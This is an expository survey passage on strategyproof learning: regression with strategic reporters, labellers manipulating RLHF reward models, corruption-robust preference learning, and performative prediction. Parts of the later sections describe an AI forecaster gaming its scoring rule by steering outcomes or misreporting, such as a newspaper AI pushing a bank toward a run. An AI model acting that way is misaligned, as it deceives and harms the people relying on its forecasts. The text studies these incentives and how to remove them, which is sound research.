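Least absolute deviations fits the eleven small shops rather than the large one, because the total absolute error is then 10 units instead of 11. But the error of 10 at the large shop gives a squared error of 100, while errors of 1 at each of the eleven small shops would give a total of only 11.

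The rule in the last row comes from Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), who settled the open question in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. The rule multiplies each person's absolute error by the square root of their leverage, which is how far their least-squares prediction would move if their label rose by one. The large shop's leverage is 0.90 and each small shop's is 0.009, so the large shop's error counts ten times as much as a small shop's. The rule remains strategyproof because leverage depends only on public features, so nobody can change their weight by lying.

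The weighted rule's squared error is at most $d+1$ times that of least squares, however many people report, where $d$ is the number of coefficients, counting any intercept. To prove this, let $r^*$ be the list of everyone's errors under least squares, $\hat r$ the list under the weighted rule, and $\tau_i$ person $i$'s leverage.

1. A model with $d$ coefficients can move the list of predictions in only $d$ independent directions. Split $\hat r$ into a part along those directions and a part at right angles to them. No choice of coefficients affects the second part, so its squared length is $\|r^*\|^2$, the same as for least squares.
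2. An error of 1 for person $i$ alone contributes a length of $\sqrt{\tau_i}$ along those directions. The first part of any list $r$ is therefore no longer than the weighted sum $W(r) = \sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,|r_i|$.
3. The rule makes this sum as small as possible, so $W(\hat r) \le W(r^*)$.
4. The leverages add up to $d$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality $W(r^*) \le \sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$.

The first part of $\hat r$ thus has squared length at most $d\,\|r^*\|^2$, and adding the second part raises the bound to $(d+1)\,\|r^*\|^2$. The researchers proposed the weights, and an OpenAI model derived the guarantee.

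No strategyproof rule can guarantee less. Take $d+1$ people whose features force their predictions to add up to zero, while their true labels add up to $t$. Least squares shares the error equally, for a total squared error of $t^2/(d+1)$. When the labels are far enough apart, the weighted rule fits everyone but one person exactly and leaves that person with the whole error, for a total of $t^2$. Huang and colleagues prove that every other strategyproof rule, and any lottery over such rules, does at least as badly for some labels.

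A different kind of lottery can do better, if honesty only has to be best on average. For a single number, the learner can return the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report the other half. Suppose the person who wants 11 reports 16. The mean rises from 5 to 6, so half the time the result is 1 closer to what they want. But one time in ten the learner picks their report, which is 5 too high. The expected gain and loss are both 0.5, so the person gains nothing on average by lying. This lottery's expected squared error is never more than 1.5 times the minimum, compared with 2 for the median. For some data the median is still better. With the five values above, its squared error is 55, while the lottery's averages 75.

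For more coefficients, the learner fits about $d/2$ randomly chosen reports exactly and uses least squares to set the remaining degrees of freedom. The ratio is then $2 - 1/(\lceil d/2\rceil + 1)$, which for ten coefficients is 1.83 instead of 11.

Whether the lottery discourages lying depends on how much people mind large errors. If the person who wants 11 minds the square of the error, reporting 16 reduces their expected loss by 5.5 through the better mean and adds only 2.5, so they gain by lying. Huang and colleagues prove that when people mind squared error, no lottery improves on $d+1$. A learner who doesn't know which kind of reporter it has would be safer with the deterministic rule, which works for both. That rule also has some experimental support, since people in a laboratory misreported less under a related rule than under least squares.

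### One labeller against the rest

In regression, each person cares about one prediction. The annotator who owns shares in a shoe company cares about what the chatbot tells everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this kind of interest. Labeller $i$'s reward for answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the answer,

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a) \rangle$$

The learner is given the features $\phi$ but not each labeller's weights $\theta_i$. Each labeller compares $n$ pairs of answers. Honest labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own weights, while strategic ones follow the same formula with other weights that they pick. The learner then produces a policy, which gives the probability of each answer to each prompt. The aim is to maximise welfare, meaning the labellers' average reward. The learner doesn't pay labellers to be honest.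 Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

One existing method estimates each labeller's weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward. A simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows how badly this can fail. Ten labellers care only about accuracy, and the shareholder cares only about mentions of her brand, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for the brand and 1 for bullet points. If everyone is honest, A gets a total reward of 9.9 and B gets 0.01.

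The shareholder now labels as if she cared only about bullet points and gave them a weight of 10, the largest the learner allows. B appears to earn a reward of 10, so the learner chooses it. Her own reward rises from 0 to 0.01, but total reward falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

The lie works in this example only because the honest labellers' preferences are weak. If each gave accuracy a weight of 2, A would earn 19.8 and the lie would fail. It would also fail if the learner put everyone's weights on the same scale, though some lies could still succeed in a closer contest.

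Methods with other aims are vulnerable too. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, so a labeller can gain by pretending to strongly dislike an answer she finds acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, this raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Why complete honesty is expensive

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that elections have a similar problem. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only voting rules under which no voter can ever gain by lying are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

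Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such election into an RLHF problem with one prompt, where each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. Each voter becomes a labeller who gives a weight of 1 to their favourite answer, slightly less to their second choice, and almost nothing to the others. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof election. Therefore, either one labeller always decides the outcome, or the method can only ever choose from at most two answers.

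A method that always follows one labeller, the dictator, can do badly. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the dictator likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have earned about 10. A method that only ever chooses between two particular answers does even worse when everyone wants a third.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. Each labeller may have a different favourite that nobody else likes, while they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The lottery then selects one of the favourites, and total welfare is again about 1 instead of 10. In general, with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, even with unlimited data.

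If rewards are never negative, letting a random labeller decide (a random dictatorship) achieves at least $1/k$ of the achievable welfare, because each of the $k$ labellers gets their favourite at least one time in $k$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that if answers can harm people, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare. This happens when a few people strongly oppose something that the majority mildly prefers.

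### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the $1/k$ bound by adding an assumption and settling for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm takes a separate dataset from each labeller and works as follows:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make that labeller's recorded choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeller was using. Its width shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.
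3. Take one set of weights from each labeller's region and compute the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible selection, to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever of those medians is least favourable to it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, stops the learner from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. The median keeps the shareholder from skewing the weights here. Ten labellers report a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on bullet points, so those are the medians despite her claimed weight of 10.

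The extra assumption is that the average feature levels that policies can reach form a hyperrectangle, or box, so the model can set each feature anywhere within its limits without affecting the others. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible, and lowers every feature with a negative one as far as possible. Only the sign of each median matters, so each feature is in effect a separate yes-or-no vote. Exaggerating doesn't help someone who wants more of a feature, and claiming to want less of it can only hurt them.

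The algorithm avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because the features in a box can change independently. In the election, the answers exclude one another, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the rest.

If the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the rule would be exactly strategyproof. But estimation errors can flip the sign of a median near zero, and a labeller might gain by allowing for that. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain to labeller $i$ from lying is at most

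$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is small when the labeller's comparisons are informative about every policy that might result. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF need good data only about the best policy, but a liar might steer the learner toward any policy. The learner chooses the pairs, so labellers can't influence $\kappa_i$. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

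The second bound limits how far the policy's welfare falls short of the optimum, if labellers are honest or follow whatever strategy is best for them regardless of what others do:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimating weights from limited data, and grows with the number of labellers unless each of them makes many more comparisons. With 100 labellers and 15 features, and ignoring the constants, logarithms and coverage, each labeller would need to make 15 million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the bound alone is no reason to expect good results from a few hundred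 comparisons per labeller.

The paper's proof is also insufficient for the first term. It treats the median as approaching the mean for any distribution of weights without heavy tails, which is false for skewed distributions. Suppose 80% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it +10. The mean is +1.2 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are. The algorithm would then minimise a feature that the learner ought to maximise. The guarantee does hold when preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean.

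### Can a language model's features vary independently?

The box is hard to believe for language models, because a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one is usually less direct. *Algorithmic Impact* makes this objection precise for models that choose between two answers to each query. The average features that such models can reach form a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments. Each query contributes one segment, which points in the direction in which its two answers differ. The zonotope is a box lined up with the features only if every pair of answers differs in a single feature. Redefining the features as combinations of the old ones doesn't help once the pairs differ in more than $d$ directions, as real pairs do.

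Without the box, exaggeration can pay again. Suppose an answer can be either detailed or brief, and three labellers have these weights:

| Labeller | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 |
| Cal | 3 | 2.5 |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 |

The learner compares the medians and makes the answer brief. If Ann claims a weight of 10 on detail, the median for detail rises to 3 and she gets the detailed answer she prefers. Total reward falls from 6.5 to 5.

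One remedy is to vote on each query instead of each feature. The learner works out which of the two answers each labeller would prefer and follows the majority, or follows a labeller chosen at random. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that both rules are strategyproof without assuming a box. A single model can reproduce the random rule's average effects, so the developer doesn't have to train one model per person. But voting doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the example, Ann and Cal outvote Ben, and the result is the same detailed answer that Ann's lie produced.

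The paper used real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared language models' answers, to estimate how much welfare the random rule loses. The loss was only a limited fraction of the optimal welfare, because the strong minorities that make the rule fail in theory rarely occurred. Some annotators still did worse than if the model had picked answers at random, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and with a model that maximised total welfare. The calculations describe each answer by only 15 features. They also assume that the recorded choices were honest, so they don't test whether people would answer honestly under a strategyproof rule.

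### Borda voting inside the reward model

Ordinary reward modelling pools all labellers' comparisons and gives each answer one score, without estimating each labeller's weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The equivalent for comparisons is an answer's average win rate against all the others.

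The theorem holds because, when the Bradley-Terry formula best fits the data, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores matches the order of the average win rates. The theorem assumes that the learner compares all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

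Under Borda, a labeller can help one answer outscore another by lying about a third. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A beats B 60% of the time and C every time, for an average of 80%. B's average is 70%, so A gets the higher score. If the two who prefer B now say that C is better than A, A's win rate against C drops to 60%. That lowers A's average to 60%, below B's 70%.

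The two labellers told the truth every time they compared A with B, so an auditor who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong. To catch the lie, the auditor would have to check comparisons that include an answer nobody wants and the trained model may never give.

*Algorithmic Impact* seems to contradict this. Labellers can gain by exaggerating under pooled RLHF because honest labellers sometimes choose the answer they like less, so they could choose their favourite more often. The paper proves that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer and the training queries resemble those in deployment. Yet the two labellers who prefer B gain by lying, even though every labeller, when honest, always chooses the answer they prefer.

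The two results make different assumptions about the trained model. *Algorithmic Impact* assumes that the model keeps choosing between pairs of answers, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Any wins that A loses through the lie then go to C, which the liars like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that training finds the single answer with the highest score. The model then never gives C, so the lie does the liars no harm. Real RLHF falls between the two. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model brings RLHF closer to picking only the top answer, which makes this lie safer for the liars.

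Borda can also fail when everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the reward model learns to prefer answers that omit them. The few who need a grant lose far more than the others gain. A median would make the same mistake because it also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Low-income users could try to correct the outcome by exaggerating their preference, but with only two answers to compare, they cannot do so if they already choose the grant information every time.

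They propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one, so that disagreement becomes visible. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing the model which criterion had been used. The features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two together. The method could help a developer find the topics on which raters disagree, but it can't show whether a rater favours a company because they own shares in it or because they like its products.

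*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes another approach, which researchers have mostly tried on auctions. A neural network learns the rule itself, and training penalises the largest gain from lying that a search can find. If the search is weak, it misses profitable lies, and the rule seems to reward lying less than it does.

### Corrupted labels and a few trusted ones

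The results so far assume that labellers know what they want and pursue it, but a theory of arbitrary corruption does not. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way. The attacker can flip preferences, alter the recorded features of the answers, or do both.

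The learner responds by trimming the data. It guesses the reward weights, keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that the guess explains best, fits new weights to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Altered features could mislead this procedure, so the learner first rescales the features and filters out suspicious ones. The versions for data with weaker coverage also consider a range of plausible weights and pick a policy that does well even under unfavourable ones.

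How much damage remains depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible policies:

| What the data cover | Error bound grows roughly as | Reduction if corruption falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All directions in feature space | $\varepsilon$ | 100-fold |
| The target policy, by a weaker standard | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 3-fold |
| The target policy, by a different standard (bounded generalised coverage ratio) | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 10-fold |

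The bounds also grow with the number of features and the length of the task.

These guarantees hold whatever the shareholder's motive, as long as she and others like her supply no more than the assumed share of comparisons. Trimming may not remove her labels if she favours her brand only when two answers are close, but the theorem still limits the harm she can do.

If every labeller has a stake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bounds give no useful guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their median for that case, but it can't guarantee good welfare if labellers act against their own interests. Chen and colleagues identified an intermediate case, where a few people are strategic and the learner doesn't know which ones, but left it for future work.

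A learner can cope with a dishonest majority if it has some ratings that it trusts. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers raters of whom only a share $\alpha$ are reliable. The rest can collude, and they know how the reliable raters behave. The learner rates a small random sample of items itself and wants to find the best share $\beta$ of all items.

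Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a large cluster. If 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate clusters can be that large. The algorithm compares each cluster with the learner's own ratings and uses the one that agrees best. But each person rates so few items that two raters seldom rate the same one, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern in the whole table. Such a pattern must exist because the reliable raters' rows are nearly the same.

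The learner cannot do this without its own ratings when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. The dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would then look equally coherent, so the learner could not tell from their ratings which group was reliable.

The number of ratings each person must give doesn't depend on the number of raters or items, provided the two grow together. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner needs on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$ ratings of its own, up to a logarithmic factor, and each rater needs on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$. With 20% reliable raters ($\alpha = 0.2$), a search for the top tenth of items ($\beta = 0.1$) and an allowed loss of 0.1 ($\epsilon = 0.1$), that is about 1,000 ratings for the learner and 12.5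 million for each rater, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the learner's figure is close to the minimum in many cases and say that the raters' figure could probably be lower. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that trusted ratings can compensate for dishonest ones than as a guide to how many ratings to buy.

It also assumes that a reliable rater is one who agrees with the learner. That is reasonable when raters judge whether a proof is correct or a translation is accurate. On a political question, there may be several large groups of honest raters, and the method would pick whichever group agreed with the person who supplied the trusted ratings. If that person works for the developer, the developer's own stake can decide the result.

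## Theorems on forecasts that change the outcome

Paying a forecaster for honest forecasts can give them a stake in the outcome. Proper scoring rules reward accuracy, but they also pay more when the outcome is nearly certain. This is harmless when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but if people act on the forecast, the forecaster can earn more by pushing them toward whatever is easiest to predict.

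Suppose a shop publishes a forecast $q$ of the probability that a popular toy will sell out by the weekend. Shoppers who expect it to sell out hurry to buy it, so the true probability is $0.2 + 0.5q$. A forecast of 0 produces a probability of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 produces 0.7. Only a forecast of 0.4 is accurate.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback invalidates economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Plotting the true probability against the published one gives a curve inside a square. If the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, it must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. An accurate forecast therefore exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the published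 forecast, but a forecaster may still prefer to publish a different one.

### Stable and optimal models

The survey's framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*. They call prediction performative when deploying a model changes the data that it tries to predict. A distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each model $\theta$, the distribution of data that follows its deployment. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on those data:

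$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

In the shop's case the model is just the number $q$, and the loss is the squared error. When the true probability is $p$, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

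| Forecast | True probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0. The shop therefore minimises the loss by announcing that the toy cannot sell out, even though it will then sell out one week in five.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current data better, from steering, which means changing the data into something easier to fit. The benefit of moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0 comes entirely from steering. On the data that the forecast of 0.4 produced, a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of 0.40, which is 0.16 worse. But publishing the forecast of 0 makes shoppers less hurried, which lowers the error by 0.20.

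### When retraining converges

Most developers deal with shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The three quantities are:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of the data. Changing the model by a distance of 1 moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, in earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
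- $\gamma$, the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit of distance from the best model.
- $\beta$, the smoothness of the loss. The slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the model or the data.

The proof compares two deployed models over one round of retraining. If the models are a distance $d$ apart, the data they produce are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Strong convexity then implies that the two retrained models are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. When the condition holds, $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ is less than 1, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this factor.

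For the shop, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \beta = 2$, so each round halves the distance to 0.4. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, and the tenth is 0.3996.

If the probability were instead $1 - q$, because shoppers avoided a shop that expected crowds, the sensitivity would be 1 and the condition would fail. A shop that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. With a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, it can fail however weakly the data depend on the model. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks, whose training losses aren't convex in the model's parameters.

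Stable and optimal models can't be very far apart when the data respond weakly. The distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the example, $L = 1$, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. Even so, the optimal forecast halves the chance that the toy sells out.

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, and the learner in Hardt and colleagues' game looks for the performatively optimal rule. Perdomo and colleagues give the first conditions under which a learner who keeps retraining reaches a loss nearly as low as that rule's.

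A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability by retraining on the current model's data. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would have changed the world.

### Experts who are paid for accuracy

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study an expert forecaster, human or AI, who understands how the forecast affects the outcome and maximises the expected score. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the expert's belief about the outcome once the forecast is public. In the shop's case, the fixed point is 0.4.

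An expert who starts at 0.4 can raise their expected score by lowering the forecast slightly. A forecast of 0.39 makes the true probability 0.395. The inaccuracy lowers the expected score by only 0.000025, because the penalty is the square of the error, but the drop in uncertainty raises it by about 0.001. Any strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the outcome's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

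The more strongly the outcome responds to the report, the further the best report can be from the truth. For two outcomes and squared error, the gap is at most the slope of the response times the report's distance from 0.5. For the shop, this bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. If the probability were $0.3 + 0.25q$, the fixed point would still be 0.4, but the best report would be 0.35 and the truth 0.3875.

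Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, show that once the slope reaches 0.5, it is always best to forecast 0 or 1. They also find an exception to the rule that steering distorts more than ordinary retraining. When the outcome moves against the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road with predicted traffic, a forecaster who plans for the response is less biased after one round than one who repeats last period's average.

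With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the expert almost honest. The general bound on the error is the slope of the response times the slope of the expert's expected payoff for an accurate forecast, divided by that payoff's curvature. If the payoff grows like $e^{Kp}$, its slope divided by its curvature is $1/K$ everywhere. With $K = 50$, an expert advising the shop would report 0.42, and the true probability would be 0.41.

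The drawback is that the score penalizes misreports very unevenly. With $K = 50$, a small misreport lowers the expert's score about 4,000 times as much when the truth is near 2/3 as when it is near 1/2. An AI trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

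Near-honesty also doesn't stop the expert from choosing between accurate forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the exponential rule, the AI does best by publishing a forecast close to 90%, which is almost accurate but very bad for the bank.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the learner likes. Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and no payoff can curve sharply enough, relative to its slope, in every direction at every point of the triangle. As the forecast's influence falls, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than proportionally. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the straight-line distance between the best report under squared-error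 scoring and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

These results apply to experts who take their own influence into account. Training that treats outcomes as given while adjusting the forecast, as repeated retraining does, leads to fixed points instead, and which one it reaches depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader is small, since no trader can move the published price enough to profit from steering the outcome.

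### Audits instead of scores

Multiplying the penalty for inaccuracy weakens the influence of an outside bribe like the umbrella shop's, but it doesn't help when the forecast itself can change the outcome. The reward for steering the outcome is part of the score, so it grows by the same factor.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the report is from the truth. Suppose the toy shop's forecaster faces an expected fine of $\frac{m}{2}(q - 0.4)^2$ on top of the squared error. The best report is then $0.4 - 0.1/m$, which is 0.3 when $m = 1$ and 0.39 when $m = 10$. As the fine gets heavier, the report gets closer to 0.4 but never reaches it. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper scoring rule, in two models of how forecasts affect events, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

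Chan's solution is to stop paying for accuracy. If the forecaster receives a flat salary and only the fine varies, the best report is exactly 0.4. But the auditor then needs a way to know that 0.4 was the right answer, which is the information the forecaster was hired to provide. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

Forecasts often affect events only through a decision someone makes after reading them. The forecaster can then predict what would follow from each possible decision. Suppose a government will impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. But a forecast that there will be an outbreak without distancing and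 none with it is correct whatever the government does.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses causal graphs to prove that, if the learner knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when any effect of the forecast on the outcome passes through the variables it conditions on.

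Ordinary scoring rules can reward lying when the forecast determines which action is taken. Suppose a manager must choose between two advertising campaigns and runs whichever one the forecaster rates higher. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has a 25% chance. A forecaster who reports both chances honestly sees A chosen and expects a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports B honestly but claims that A has only a 20% chance sees B chosen and expects a lower error of 0.19. Nobody can check the claim about A, because A never runs. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the original version of this example in 2010.

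Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the manager's choice turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the campaigns, so that the forecaster never gains by getting the worse one chosen. The manager must be able to put a number on every result, which is easy for sales and hard for most policy decisions.

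The other is to remove uncertainty from the score. If the same forecast $q$ covers $n$ similar events and a share $\hat p$ of them occur, the forecaster's penalty is

$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the truth for any $n \geq 2$. For the toy shop, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 0.4, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the outcome. But the learner needs several comparable outcomes under the same forecast, whereas a central bank, for example, gets only one inflation rate.

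### Forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses two or more forecasters to remove the reward for steering the outcome. Each forecaster receives its accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no forecaster gains by bringing it about.

Suppose two forecasters advise the manager, who believes the more favourable forecast for each campaign. If one claims 20% for A while the other honestly says 50%, the manager still runs A. The liar's expected squared error is then 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09. If both claim 20%, the manager runs B and they tie, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager takes the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Among rules that treat all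 outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Forecasts for rejected actions need not be accurate unless the manager sometimes chooses at random.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Competition removes the interest in the outcome that the scoring rule created, but not a stake that a forecaster already had. For example, a forecaster who owns the agency behind campaign B could claim that it has a 60% chance, and the manager would run it. The lie lowers the owner's score by $(0.6-0.25)^2 = 0.12$, which the owner will accept if the contract is worth more.

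Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight possible actions. The training signal passed through the decision, so the networks were rewarded for steering it. Without competition, the networks became less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

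### When the sample and the population both react

A developer usually tries a model on some people before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can learn from such a trial when people react to the model's predictions, both during the trial and after the release. One example is a route-planning app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

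They prove upper bounds on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. Apart from the usual sampling error, the bounds depend on $m/n$, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response. If that share stays fixed, collecting more data does not bring the bounds down to zero. The bounds can also grow with each round of retraining, exponentially if the data and the model respond strongly enough to each other.

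They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An employment agency that uses predictions to decide who gets job training wants to change many people's prospects, but the more it changes, the weaker the guarantee it can draw from its records about the next group. In a sample of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the bound on the extra error is 0.30, and these people account for 0.29 of it. For comparison, giving everyone a 50% chance would score 0.69 on the same scale. The records contain no actual predictions, so the figures only illustrate the bound. A weaker guarantee also doesn't prove that the predictions themselves get worse.

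In the worst case, San Francisco's drivers, who make up the sample, behave just as the app predicted, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Retraining on the sample would then make the app look better and better. Rodemann and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model that the developer fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later data only to estimate how many people react. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem favours retraining because it assumes that the data come from the same population that the model will serve.

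### Graders whose verdicts shape later data

A grader of AI outputs can influence the evidence people use to check it. Suppose a grader states the probability $q$ that an answer is acceptable, and reviewers who see this number approve the answer with probability $0.2 + 0.5q$. If the developer keeps retraining the grader on their decisions, its stated probability settles at 0.4, which exactly matches the 40% of answers that reviewers approve. But reviewers who had never seen the number might have approved 10% or 70%, and no one could tell this from the records. Verdicts can also change the answers when developers use them to train a model, and a model may shape its own preference data.

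Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. This lack of contradiction follows from the definition of stability, so it applies to any grader that retraining no longer changes. Real graders may not reach that point. The convergence theorem requires strong convexity and assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but a trained chatbot's answers also reflect earlier graders' verdicts.

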